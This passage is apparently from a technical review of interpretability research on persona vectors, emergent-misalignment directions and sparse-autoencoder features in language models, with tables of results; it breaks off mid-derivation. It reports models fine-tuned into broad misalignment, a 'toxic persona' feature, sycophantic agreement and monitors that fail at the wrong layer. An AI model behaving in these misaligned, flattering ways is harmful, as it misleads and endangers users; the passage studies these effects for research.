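The high similarities thus depend on the data sets sharing a conversational format. Changing only the format of the medical advice lowered the similarity to 0.46, so these directions encode much about format as well as any misalignment. Gao and colleagues similarly found that late-layer directions for social norms encoded the answer letter.

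The researchers then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Before removal, 4.5% of its answers were both misaligned and coherent. Removing the model's own direction at layer 32 lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction at the same layer raised it to 15.3%.

The increase is hard to explain by geometry alone, because the two directions are almost perpendicular and removing one leaves the other nearly unchanged at that layer. The insecure-code direction may normally help suppress harmful answers in the medical model, or later layers may react to its removal. The result comes from one model and one layer, with a low starting rate, so it doesn't show how often removal backfires, only that removing a direction taken from one misaligned model can't be assumed safe as a way to correct another.

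Within one model, a single direction was still effective. Removing the medical model's own direction eliminated about 70% of its misaligned answers. In another experiment, Li and colleagues used regression to fit one direction to the harmfulness scores of each of three fine-tuned models. It predicted which rewordings of a question would draw more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, compared with −0.06 to 0.69 for the difference of means. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow training shifts activations in similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated test prompts. One fine-tuned model can therefore change mostly along a direction shared across prompts, while two models trained on different data change along different directions.

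This test case is only partly about character traits, because the misalignment directions come from fine-tuned models, while most persona vectors come from one unchanged model under different prompts. Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models were less harmful on prompts whose activations lay further from the average of the training data (an average correlation of −0.75 over four models). The average correlation was only −0.08 when a system prompt told the original models to be evil. A vector for evil obtained by prompting and a misalignment direction obtained by fine-tuning may therefore capture different things, even if both make a model more harmful.

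### Truth cones and hidden size

The studies so far mostly compare directions that researchers happened to find. Yu and colleagues instead searched for truth cones, which contain several directions with the same effect. Truth is not a character trait, but their study covers several model sizes. They asked five models to answer yes or no to simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. For each cone of one to five dimensions, they removed 64 random mixtures of its directions, one at a time, and counted how many correct answers became wrong. The directions worked best at 60 to 75% of the model's depth. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that became wrong.

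| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |

One direction was enough to steer the trait in every model, and in the larger models at least five perpendicular directions were each enough. A behaviour that one direction can steer may therefore have several such directions. The larger models' scores were still near 100% at the largest number of directions tested, so the table doesn't show how many directions these models have or whether the 14B model has more than the 7B model.

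The test is fairly easy to pass, because the models could answer only "Yes" or "No". If removing a direction made a model answer "No" to everything, every true statement would count as a success. Yu and colleagues trained the cones to leave answers to unrelated instructions unchanged, which limits general damage but wouldn't rule out a bias toward "No".

Similarly, in work on refusal, larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family appeared to support refusal cones of more dimensions. These comparisons are relevant to hidden size because larger models in a family are usually wider. The number of layers can't explain the difference between the two smaller Qwen models, because the 3B model has more layers than the 7B model. But the larger models are also more capable, and the cone search is more flexible in wider models, so the Qwen comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hidden size.

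The pattern may not carry over to character traits. Answering yes or no, or refusing or complying, is a choice between two outcomes that the first few words often settle, and many different interventions could change the outcome. A trait varies in degree and shows throughout an answer, and the text has to stay coherent as the trait gets stronger. The requirement that every mixture in a cone produce the same behaviour is also harder to apply to traits. If one vector makes a model sadistic and another makes it ruthless in pursuit of a goal, they belong to the same cone only if the judge counts both as evil.

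The counts from iterative removal don't grow with width either. Qwen2.5-7B has a smaller hidden size than Llama 3 8B but needed more removals for every persona. The two models come from different families, and the counts are poor estimates of dimension, so this is only weak evidence that width matters less for personas than it seems to for truth and refusal.

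## Clusters of features behind one trait

Iterative removal and cone searches look for the directions behind one behaviour at a time. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions without labels, and researchers then check which entries respond to the behaviour, usually finding several. The number depends on the dictionary as well as the model, so finding more entries in a larger model doesn't by itself mean that the model uses more directions to represent the trait.

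### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the version that OpenAI uses. It processes one activation $h$ at a time:

1. It subtracts a fixed vector $b$, which it learns in training.
2. An encoder matrix gives each of the $n$ features in the dictionary a score.
3. It keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The results are the feature activations $z_i$.
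4. A decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions $d_i$ of the active features, each multiplied by its $z_i$.

With $e$ for the part that the decoder fails to rebuild, this gives

$$h=b+\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_i\,d_i+e$$

Training minimizes $e$ over a very large number of activations, but the part left over still affects the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with versions rebuilt from 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

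### OpenAI's persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, applied this method to GPT-4o. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features, 64 of them active at each token, on the middle layer of the base model. They also induced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on bad advice in fields such as health and car maintenance, and on insecure code. They then looked for the features responsible:

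1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 prompts and averaged each feature's activation over the tokens, leaving out the system message.
2. They ranked the features by how much the average rose, $\Delta_i=\bar z_i^{\,\text{after}}-\bar z_i^{\,\text{before}}$, averaged over nine fine-tuned models.
3. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features, at 0.4 times the typical length of the activations.
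4. They took the 40 features that produced the most misaligned answers, tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, and kept the highest strength at which at most 10% of answers were incoherent.
5. They selected the ten features with the strongest effects.

The count of ten therefore depends partly on where the search stopped. The table lists the features from strongest to weakest effect, with each one's rank from step 2.

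| Rank by rise | Label | Text that activates the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech by morally questionable characters |
| 89 | Sarcastic advice | Satire that encourages reckless schemes |
| 31 | Sarcasm and satire | Sarcastic reported speech |
| 55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters |
| 340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic opposites of common sense |
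| 274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction |
| 401 | Miscellaneous fiction | Narration in mixed genres |
| 249 | Understatement | Stories that play down serious events |
| 269 | Scathing review | Snarky reviews |
| 573 | First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue |

Wang and colleagues interpret the first four features as personas. The toxic persona feature is the clearest case, because it responds strongly to prompts that ask the model to play a character without limits. It separated those prompts from harmless ones with an ROC AUC of 0.96, and from other attempts to get around the model's safety training with an AUC of 0.93. The other six relate more to tone or genre than to a character.

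Adding any of the ten features made GPT-4o more misaligned, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. The kind of misalignment depended on the feature. The toxic persona feature produced answers in the style of a comically evil character and more recommendations of illegal acts, but it did not increase factual errors. The sarcasm and satire feature produced factual errors, and the sarcasm in fiction feature had the largest effect on how often answers were absurd.

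Training on obviously wrong advice raised the activation of the features for sarcasm and satire and for sarcasm in fiction, while training on subtly wrong advice raised that of the understatement feature. The directions of all ten features were more similar to one another than those of random features, but far from identical. The four most similar all concerned sarcasm.

OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), complicates the idea of a fixed cluster by examining features whose activation fell after fine-tuning. The feature that fell most responds to the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Steering it back up reduced both misaligned and incoherent answers to below 1% in every misaligned model. Many of the features that restored good behaviour had little effect when the researchers reduced their activation in the original model, so they aren't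 simply the misaligned features with the sign reversed.

The other follow-up questions the ranking itself, since a feature can rise a lot without causing the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead estimate how much a feature contributed to a given answer:

$$\delta_i=-(g\cdot d_i)\,\big((h-\bar h)\cdot d_i\big)$$

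Here $g$ is the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the activation, and $\bar h$ is the average activation over many prompts. The score is high when the feature is more active than usual and increasing its activation would make the answer more likely. The ranking uses this score minus the score for an aligned answer to the same prompt. Its top 100 features included more that steered misalignment than the top 100 ranked by activation change.

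In one paper, the same feature, labeled "provocative", ranked highest for both misalignment and inappropriate agreement with users' beliefs. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and inappropriate agreement by 40%. The features behind one trait can therefore also belong to another trait's cluster.

### Replications on four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, to cancel out changes that come from the field alone. For each field, they took the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most, and picked candidates by reading automatically generated descriptions of what each feature responds to. They then steered the ordinary, aligned model with each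 candidate.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden size | 4,096 | 3,584 | 3,584 | 5,376 |
| Features in the dictionary | 131,000 | 131,000 | 131,000 | 262,000 |
| Features per unit of hidden size | 32 | 37 | 37 | 49 |
| Active features per token | 64 | 64 | about 100 | 50 |
| Layer (relative depth) | 11 (0.34) | 15 (0.54) | 20 (0.48) | 31 (0.50) |
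| Candidates | 33 | 25 | 39 | 29 |
| Candidates that caused misalignment | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Misaligned answers with the strongest feature | 24.6% | 16.3% | 35.0% | 62.1% |
| Misaligned answers after fine-tuning, at most | 22.9% | 24.6% | 27.5% | 35.0% |

The main finding from GPT-4o, that a handful of features can each cause broad misalignment, holds up. In three of the four models, the strongest feature causes it more often than fine-tuning does. The effect depends on which feature is added. In the three smaller models, 50 random features from the same pools produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the candidate features. As in GPT-4o, different features bring out different behaviour. On the same prompt, the three strongest features in Gemma 2 9B produced megalomania, rigid rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilisation.

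Gemma 3 27B, the widest model, has the most features that caused misalignment, but the number doesn't rise with hidden size among the other three. Llama is wider than Qwen and Gemma 2 9B and has the fewest. Gemma 3 27B also has the largest dictionary, both in absolute terms and relative to its hidden size, and the dictionaries for Llama and Qwen were made by a different team than those for the Gemma models.

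The choice of layer may have lowered Qwen's count, because Vetter and colleagues didn't test layer 20, where Big Five steering works best in that model. They note that a systematic search over layers would have taken too much computing.

There is less evidence on ordinary character traits. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) ranks the features of an 8B model at layer 19 by how strongly they promote or suppress each personality trait, then intervenes on the top features in each list. Because the length of each list is a chosen setting, the method can't show how many features a trait uses.

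### Feature splitting

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a feature for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters. In a larger dictionary, it split into three features, for letters, digits and encoded text.

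In one study, researchers trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, whose hidden size is 768. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, and many of those carried information the smallest had missed. The other 879 each resembled at least one feature in the smallest dictionary. A larger dictionary therefore contains both new content and finer versions of old content, even though the model hasn't changed.

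Splitting happens because training rewards using few features at a time. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six features could describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine features, one for each combination, could do so with only one active.

The same can happen to a trait. Suppose a model has a hidden size of 3, with one coordinate for sarcasm, one for fiction and one for advice. Its average activations are:

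| | Sarcastic | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | $(4,3,0)$ | $(0,3,0)$ |
| Advice | $(4,0,3)$ | $(0,0,3)$ |

A dictionary of three features can assign one feature to each coordinate. The sarcasm feature is higher by 4 in sarcastic answers than in plain ones, and the other two features don't change, so one feature represents sarcasm.

A dictionary with four features can instead learn "sarcastic fiction" with direction $(0.8,0.6,0)$, "sarcastic advice" with direction $(0.8,0,0.6)$, "plain fiction" with $(0,1,0)$ and "plain advice" with $(0,0,1)$. Each activation then needs only one feature. For example, $(4,3,0)$ is 5 times the first direction. If fiction and advice are equally common, adding sarcasm raises each sarcastic feature by 2.5 on average and lowers each plain one by 1.5. Sarcasm now involves four features, although the model is the same.

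The two sarcastic features have a cosine similarity of 0.64. Steering with either one would make the toy model more sarcastic, with a tilt towards fiction or advice. Wang and colleagues found several similar sarcasm features in GPT-4o, each with a slightly different kind of sarcasm. This pattern could come from feature splitting or from the model really having several separate directions for sarcasm.

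An autoencoder's settings also affect splitting. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word in Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Gemma models. In one autoencoder, detecting words that start with L took two features, while N took one. Splitting was more frequent in autoencoders that allowed fewer features to be active at once.

A related effect, absorption, can hide a general feature altogether. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as a concept's feature failing to activate on some examples of that concept, and reports that it becomes more common as dictionaries get wider and sparser. A general "evil" feature might stay off whenever a "fantasy villain" feature is on, so a ranking by activation change would underrate it. A trait that varies along a curve could also use more features as the dictionary grows. *Understanding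 sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examines how such curved features affect autoencoder scaling.

### A trait direction as a weighted sum

The toy example has the same trait direction whichever dictionary describes it. With four features, the changes add up to

$$2.5\,(0.8,0.6,0)+2.5\,(0.8,0,0.6)-1.5\,(0,1,0)-1.5\,(0,0,1)=(4,0,0)$$

which is also the difference between the average sarcastic and the average plain activation. This follows from the decoder equation. Averaging it over the responses that show a trait and over those that show the opposite, then subtracting, gives

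$$v=\sum_i\big(\bar z_i^{+}-\bar z_i^{-}\big)\,d_i+\big(\bar e^{+}-\bar e^{-}\big)$$

The constant $b$ cancels, so a trait direction is a sum of feature directions, each weighted by the change in that feature's average activation between the two kinds of response, plus whatever the autoencoder missed. Wang and colleagues ranked features by the same quantity but compared two models.

The order of the steps matters because putting the finished direction through the encoder gives misleading results, according to *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024). Steering vectors are much shorter than ordinary activations, and the subtraction removes components that all activations share. Rescaling corrects the length but doesn't restore those components. The encoder also can't give features negative weights, and the toy example needs two.

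One direction and a cluster of features can describe the same vector, so finding ten features doesn't refute the claim that one direction is enough. Finding that different training data raise different features doesn't refute it either. If every answer in the toy model were fiction, the changes would be 5 for sarcastic fiction and −3 for plain fiction, and the sum would still be $(4,0,0)$. Comparing the trait directions directly is a better test and doesn't require a dictionary. In Li and colleagues' comparison, misalignment directions from medical advice and insecure code differed.

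A cluster of features could be tested the same way as the three evil vectors could, by removing the part its features share and steering with the rest. In the toy model, removing $(1,0,0)$ from the two sarcastic features leaves only their fiction and advice components, so steering with either remainder should not produce sarcasm.

### Separating dictionary size from hidden size

A fair comparison would use models of different hidden sizes from one family. Researchers would train dictionaries for each model on the same text, at the same relative depth and with the same number of active features, and would choose candidate features by the same rule. The dictionary size would be a fixed multiple of the hidden size. A multiple of 32, for instance, gives 114,688 features at a hidden size of 3,584 and 262,144 at 8,192.

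Making each dictionary the same multiple of its model's hidden size isn't enough, because the wider model still gets the larger dictionary and could split features more for that reason alone. The researchers would also need to compare the models at the same absolute dictionary size, and to vary the size within each model. If the cluster grew only with the dictionary, splitting would explain it. If it grew with hidden size whether the dictionaries were matched by multiple or by absolute size, the model would be the more likely cause.

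Gao and colleagues come closest to this design. They trained autoencoders, each with 32 active features, on models of increasing size that share GPT-4's architecture, and found that larger models need more features to reach the same reconstruction error. A dictionary of the same size would therefore describe a larger model less accurately, so a comparison should also report reconstruction error. They didn't study character traits, and no published experiment of this kind seems to have done so.

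## How many dimensions many traits share

Directions for different traits can overlap. If warmth and patience shift a model's activations in much the same way, the two traits together take up little more than one dimension. Bhandari and colleagues used this overlap to steer the Big Five within a small shared space. Counting the dimensions that hundreds of traits span together is therefore another way to test whether wider models spread character over more directions. The most useful comparison comes from Lu and colleagues, who ran the same procedure on three models of different hidden sizes.

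### One procedure on three models

Lu and colleagues took the centred vectors for their 275 roles and 240 traits at the middle layer of each model and counted how many principal components explain 70% of the variance. The table adds each model's hidden size and gives the counts as a share of it.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden size | 4,608 | 5,120 | 8,192 |
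| Role vectors | 448 | 463 | 377 |
| Components for 70% of role variance | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Share of hidden size | 0.09% | 0.16% | 0.23% |
| Trait vectors | 239 | 240 | 240 |
| Components for 70% of trait variance | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Share of hidden size | 0.09% | 0.08% | 0.09% |

All six counts are far below the maximum possible for that many vectors. If Llama's 377 role vectors varied equally along all 376 dimensions they can span, explaining 70% of the variance would take 264 components instead of 19. For 240 trait vectors, it would take 168 components.

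Llama is the widest model and needs the most components for both roles and traits. Its hidden size is 1.8 times Gemma's, and it needs almost 5 times as many components for roles but only 1.75 times as many for traits. The trait count is therefore nearly the same share of the hidden size in both models.

### Whether hidden size explains the counts

The component counts for roles don't closely follow hidden size. Qwen is only 11% wider than Gemma but needs twice as many components. A power law in hidden size would require an exponent of about 6.6 between Gemma and Qwen but about 1.8 between Qwen and Llama, so something other than width must account for at least part of the difference.

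Many differences between the models could explain the dimension count. Three developers trained them on different data and shaped their assistants differently. Llama also has the most layers and more than twice as many parameters as either of the others. With only three models, any property that happens to be largest in Llama will seem to drive the count.

The strength of the first component could also greatly affect how many components it takes to reach a given share of the variance. Suppose two models each have 20 minor axes with a variance of 1. In one model, the main axis has a variance of 40, so the total is 60 and three components reach 70%. In the other, the main axis has a variance of 20, and reaching 70% takes nine components. Both models vary along 21 axes, but the count is three times as high in the second because its main axis is weaker. A low count can therefore mean that one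 axis is very strong, not that the model lacks other axes.

The mix of role vectors may have affected the first component, because one role could yield two vectors, one of them from answers in which the model still called itself an AI. The totals imply that at least 173 roles yielded both vectors in Gemma, 188 in Qwen and 102 in Llama. A role's two vectors probably differ mainly in how much the model still behaves like an assistant, which is close to what the first component measures, so more pairs would strengthen that component and lower the dimension count. This could explain part of the gap between Llama and the other two models, but not the gap between Gemma and Qwen, whose totals are similar.

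Noise in the role vectors could also have raised the count most in Llama, the widest model.

The trait counts are a fairer comparison because the models have almost the same set of vectors, one per trait. If the count were proportional to hidden size, we would expect 4.4 components for Qwen and 7.1 for Llama based on Gemma's 4, close to the 4 and 7 that Lu and colleagues found. But the same counts could arise if Gemma and Qwen were alike and Llama differed for reasons unrelated to width. The counts also come from one layer per model and one threshold. Because they are so small, a difference of one component changes the share by up to a quarter.

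### What the three models have in common

Lu and colleagues could not compare principal components directly across these models, because one model's coordinates don't correspond to another's. Instead, they computed the cosine similarity between each role vector and a component to see how the roles line up along it, then correlated these similarities between models. They did the same for traits.

| Component | Roles | Traits |
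|---|---|---|
| First | Above 0.92 for every pair of models | Above 0.81 for every pair |
| Second | Qwen and Llama 0.89; Gemma with either, below 0.61 | Qwen and Llama 0.86; every pair above 0.70 |
| Third | Qwen and Llama 0.56; Gemma with either, near 0 | Qwen and Llama 0.91; Gemma with either, above 0.72 |

The first role component runs from characters such as *bard*, *trickster* and *ghost* to ones such as *evaluator*, *analyst* and *consultant*. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles, the model's default assistant is only 0.03 from the nearer end of this component, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the next nine components. The Assistant Axis has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with this component at the middle layer.

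After the first component, the role components differ between models. In Qwen and Llama, the second separates collective characters such as *swarm* and *hive* from individuals such as *teenager* and *amateur*. In Gemma, it separates informal characters such as *chef* and *bartender* from systematic ones such as *theorist* and *synthesizer*. The trait components are more similar across models. The first separates calm, conscientious traits from impulsive or hostile ones in all three models, and the third roughly separates approachable traits from erudite ones.

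Comparing components by rank can overstate the differences. When two components have nearly equal variance, a small change in the data can rotate them within the plane they span. A rotation of 45 degrees would lower each component's cosine similarity with its counterpart to 0.71, even though the pair still spanned the same plane. Gemma's second and third role components might therefore be more like the other models' than they appear in the table. Comparing the whole space spanned by the leading components would avoid this problem.

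It is also unclear what Llama's extra dimensions represent. The comparison covers only the first three components, but Llama needs 19 for roles. The other 16 could represent finer distinctions between characters that the smaller models don't make, or just noise.

To test whether instruction tuning creates these axes, Lu and colleagues ran the public base version of Gemma 2 27B on the texts that the instruction-tuned version had written in each role and repeated the analysis. The base model's first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the tuned model. The persona axes therefore probably come mostly from pretraining.

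They also report that the base and tuned vectors for each role had a cosine similarity above 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, if they compared the vectors before centring, the part that all roles share could produce nearly all of the similarity. For example, two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.99 if they share a part of length 10 and their individual parts have length 1 and are perpendicular to the shared part and to each other. The similarity of the components is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the shared part. But both models processed identical text, so some of the agreement may come from the words themselves. A base model that wrote its own text in character might vary along somewhat different axes.

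### How much of ordinary activity the persona axes cover

The components of persona space explain 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations on ordinary chat responses. Lu and colleagues suggest that much of the rest reflects the content and syntax of the response.

These percentages are more impressive the fewer components they come from. On average, $k$ random directions in a space of $d$ coordinates capture $k/d$ of the variance, however unevenly the activations vary. If the percentages come from the 4, 8 or 19 components that explain 70% of the role variance, the same number of random directions would capture at most 0.23%, and the persona axes would capture more than 80 times as much. If they come from all the components that the role vectors can span, random directions would capture between 4.6% and 9.7%, and the persona axes would capture only about two to seven times as much.

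Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Prompts that change a model's style and vocabulary tend to shift its activations along these high-variance directions, whether or not the prompts describe a character. The overlap with chat activations shows that role vectors vary in directions that matter in ordinary use, but not that those directions are specific to personas.

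### 385 traits and two human dimensions

A second measurement, from *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026), covers more traits but only one, narrower model, Qwen2.5-7B, which has a hidden size of 3,584. The traits came from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers rated fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. Each prompt combined a character with a trait, such as "You are Petyr Baelish from Game of Thrones, known for being cunning". For each end of a scale, the model answered 10 scenarios as 5 characters, 3 times each, which gave 150 responses. A judge model filtered the responses, and the difference of means at layer 20 became the trait vector. This produced usable vectors for 385 scales.

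The first two principal components explained 59% of the variance (37% and 22%), and the third explained less than 10%. The participation ratio was 5.16, and explaining 90% of the variance took 21 components, so the space has two strong axes and many weaker ones.

Geng and colleagues don't use the 70% threshold, but their figures imply that between four and nine components would reach it. The first three components explain less than 70%, so the count is at least four. Components 3 to 21 together explain about 31%, and each explains no more than the one before, so components 3 to 9 must explain at least 11%, which puts the count at nine or fewer. If the count were proportional to hidden size, as the trait counts for the three larger models seem to suggest, it would be about three at this width. Instead, the narrowest model needs at least as many components as Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. This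 doesn't support the count growing with width, but it doesn't rule that out either, because the trait lists, prompts and layers all differed.

The tail may contain variation from the choice of characters as well as from the traits. When Geng and colleagues built a trait's vector from different pairs of characters, the vectors had a median correlation of only 0.60 with one another. Averaging over five pairs removes only some of this variation.

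Centring the trait vectors, which means subtracting their average, changes little here because that average was only 6.8% as long as a typical trait vector.

One of the two strong axes separates knowledgeable, precise traits from ignorant or vague ones, and the other separates warm, friendly traits from cold or hostile ones. As early as 1968, psychologists had found two very similar dimensions in how people judge personality. Geng and colleagues computed the correlation between every two traits in human ratings and the correlation between the same two traits' vectors in the model. Across all pairs, these two sets of correlations correlated at 0.77. Leaving out pairs of traits that people treat as near-synonyms lowered this to 0.71. For 220 traits where prompts without any character name also worked, the result was 0.64 with those prompts and 0.78 with prompts that included the name.

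The researchers still found agreement, with a correlation of 0.61, after removing the first and strongest component from every trait vector. Some of the smaller components therefore also represent relations between traits that people recognise.

This result suggests a reason the number of trait dimensions might not grow with width. If a model learns from text which traits go together, and people describe one another mostly in terms of warmth and competence, then a wider model trained on similar text should learn much the same axes. The number of dimensions would depend more on human language and the list of traits than on the model. The similar trait components in Gemma, Qwen and Llama fit this explanation. Geng and colleagues covered only one model, so measuring the same 385 traits in small and large Qwen models would be a direct test.

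### Eight reasoning personas

Herrmann and colleagues measured their much smaller set of eight reasoning personas, each representing a step in solving a problem, in four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

| Model | Layer | Average distance between personas | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 | 0.73 | 3.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 23 | 0.52 | 2.83 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 9 | 0.58 | 2.68 |
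| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 31 | 0.45 | 1.85 |

The distance is 1 minus the absolute cosine similarity, so 1 means perpendicular. The highest possible effective rank for eight vectors is 8.

The smallest model has the lowest rank, but the layers differ so much that this is weak evidence about the effect of hidden size. The researchers had chosen each model's layer by how well steering worked there, using a different set of personas. If they measured the vectors at those same layers, Qwen's come from the first layer and Nemotron's from the last. The models in the top two rows have the same hidden size, because DeepSeek built its model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B, yet their ranks differ by 0.9. The models in the second and last rows differ in size, and their ranks differ by 1.0.

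The low ranks may also come mostly from the shared prompt template and the lack of centring. Eight vectors of equal length with pairwise cosine similarities of 0.5 have an effective rank of 2.9, even if half of each vector's squared length comes from one shared component and the persona-specific parts are perpendicular to it and to each other. Three of the four models have ranks close to this value or below it.

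### Contraction in larger models

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) report in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that persona representations contract in models of up to 90 billion parameters, an effect they call persona manifold collapse. Each persona describes a person for the model to imitate, such as a survey respondent or a customer. The simplest descriptions specify only age and gender, and richer ones add education, then a decision-making style, then a background. The model answered the same questions about tastes and attitudes as each persona. For each persona, the researchers averaged the last-layer activations over the answers, and they then measured the mean distance between personas.

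| Model | Age and gender | Plus education | Plus decision style | Plus background | Total fall | Fall in the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.81 | 4.40 | 3.51 | 3.60 | 54% | 23% |
| Qwen 72B (vision) | 14.38 | 7.55 | 6.33 | 5.90 | 59% | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 90B (vision) | 14.19 | 7.89 | 7.17 | 6.43 | 55% | 29% |

A caption in the paper gives somewhat different distances for the 72B model, but the fall is large in both sets of figures. In all three instruction-tuned models, about 81% of the fall happened when the researchers added education.

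The result is surprising because if each attribute shifted the activations by a fixed amount regardless of the rest of the prompt, the mean squared distance between personas would grow with every attribute. Age and gender must therefore have a weaker effect on the activations when the description also mentions education. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the reason, since rewriting the same attributes at lengths from 15 to more than 2,000 tokens didn't consistently change the distances.

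The richer personas could be closer together and still differ in as many ways as before, because distances can shrink without changing the participation ratio. The contraction is almost as large in the 8B model as in the two large ones, so it gives no evidence of an effect of size or width. It is much larger in the instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, which suggests that tuning a model to be an assistant makes its imitations of different people more alike.

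Some of this similarity also appears in the answers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested whether a model gives different answers when it imitates groups of people who disagree strongly. The correlation between human and model disagreement ranged from −0.37 to 0.30 across political opinions, moral dilemmas and the appeal of websites. The distance between personas also depended on the attributes used to build them. In the 72B model, ten personas built from attributes that had worked well in earlier tests were 15.8 apart on average, compared with 5.9 for ten built from attributes that had worked badly.

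### Whether a small number makes persona space real

The philosophy paper *Where is the Mind?* makes the strongest claim about these counts, treating the low number of dimensions as evidence that a model's characters have a common internal structure. It argues that a single dimension could not capture all the ways in which characters differ. If persona space had as many dimensions as the residual stream, no small set of features would organise the characters, and there would be hardly any structure. Lu and colleagues found 4, 8 and 19 dimensions, which fall between these extremes. On this view, the many characters a model can play would come from different positions along a few axes.

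The paper uses this to support the idea that a persona could be a candidate for an individual mind. If a few numbers locate a character, an observer can predict its behaviour without a separate description of each character. The paper acknowledges that the evidence comes from one study of fairly small open models and 275 roles, and that a space with few dimensions does not necessarily have a separate region for each persona.

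The weakest step is comparing Gemma's 4 components with the residual stream's hidden size, given as 4,098 (the correct figure is 4,608). The 448 role vectors can span at most 447 dimensions, so the count was bound to be a small share of the hidden size. A better benchmark is the 313 components Gemma would need if role variance were spread evenly, and 4 is still far below that. But without a shuffled baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the low count is specific to characters.

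The count also leaves out 30% of the variance, which may still affect behaviour. Describing traits with 19 axes is less concise than with 4, and if the count does grow with model size, the largest current models could need many more.

Other evidence that the structure is real doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. The first role component orders hundreds of characters almost identically in three families of models, and it also appears in base Gemma. The trait axes in Qwen2.5-7B match how people relate traits to one another, although human ratings were used only to choose example characters for the vectors. Capping models' activations along the Assistant Axis reduces harmful answers, so at least that axis affects their behavior.

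*Where is the Mind?* adds a causal experiment with Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation in which the model had drifted into a mystical character that claims to be conscious. While a model writes, it stores a summary of each earlier token at every layer (the keys and values that attention reads). The researchers shifted these summaries towards the assistant by about 15% at layers 32 to 47, only for tokens the model itself had written, and left the text of the conversation unchanged. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the edited model always called itself a language model. On twelve further questions, the edit lowered a judge's score for the mystical character from 5.5 to 2.1 out of 9.

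The character the model plays therefore depends partly on its earlier position along the axis, not only on the words in the conversation. This is good evidence that the model uses the axis, though it comes from a single conversation in a single model. The test also covered only the strongest axis, and nobody has run a comparable one on the other seven components needed to explain 70% of the role variance in Qwen, or on the other 18 in Llama.

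## Using a small model's layer and direction on a larger model

A persona vector from Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 coordinates and the residual stream of Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192, so the vector can't be added directly to the larger model's activations. Researchers have to extract the direction again in the larger model or fit a map between the two models' activations. Even then, they often reuse the small model's layer and steering strength and still assume that one direction is enough.

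Using the wrong layer usually harms steering more than monitoring, because probe scores change less from layer to layer than steering effects do. But it can also make a monitor fail. In Llama 3.3 70B, for example, a monitor for a conversation partner's expertise would work at layer 8 but not at the middle layer.

### A shift spread over several directions

Suppose that adopting a persona shifts the activation by a vector of length $s$, spread evenly over $m$ perpendicular unit directions $b_1,\dots,b_m$:

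$$\Delta=\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}b_i,\qquad \langle\Delta,b_1\rangle=\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

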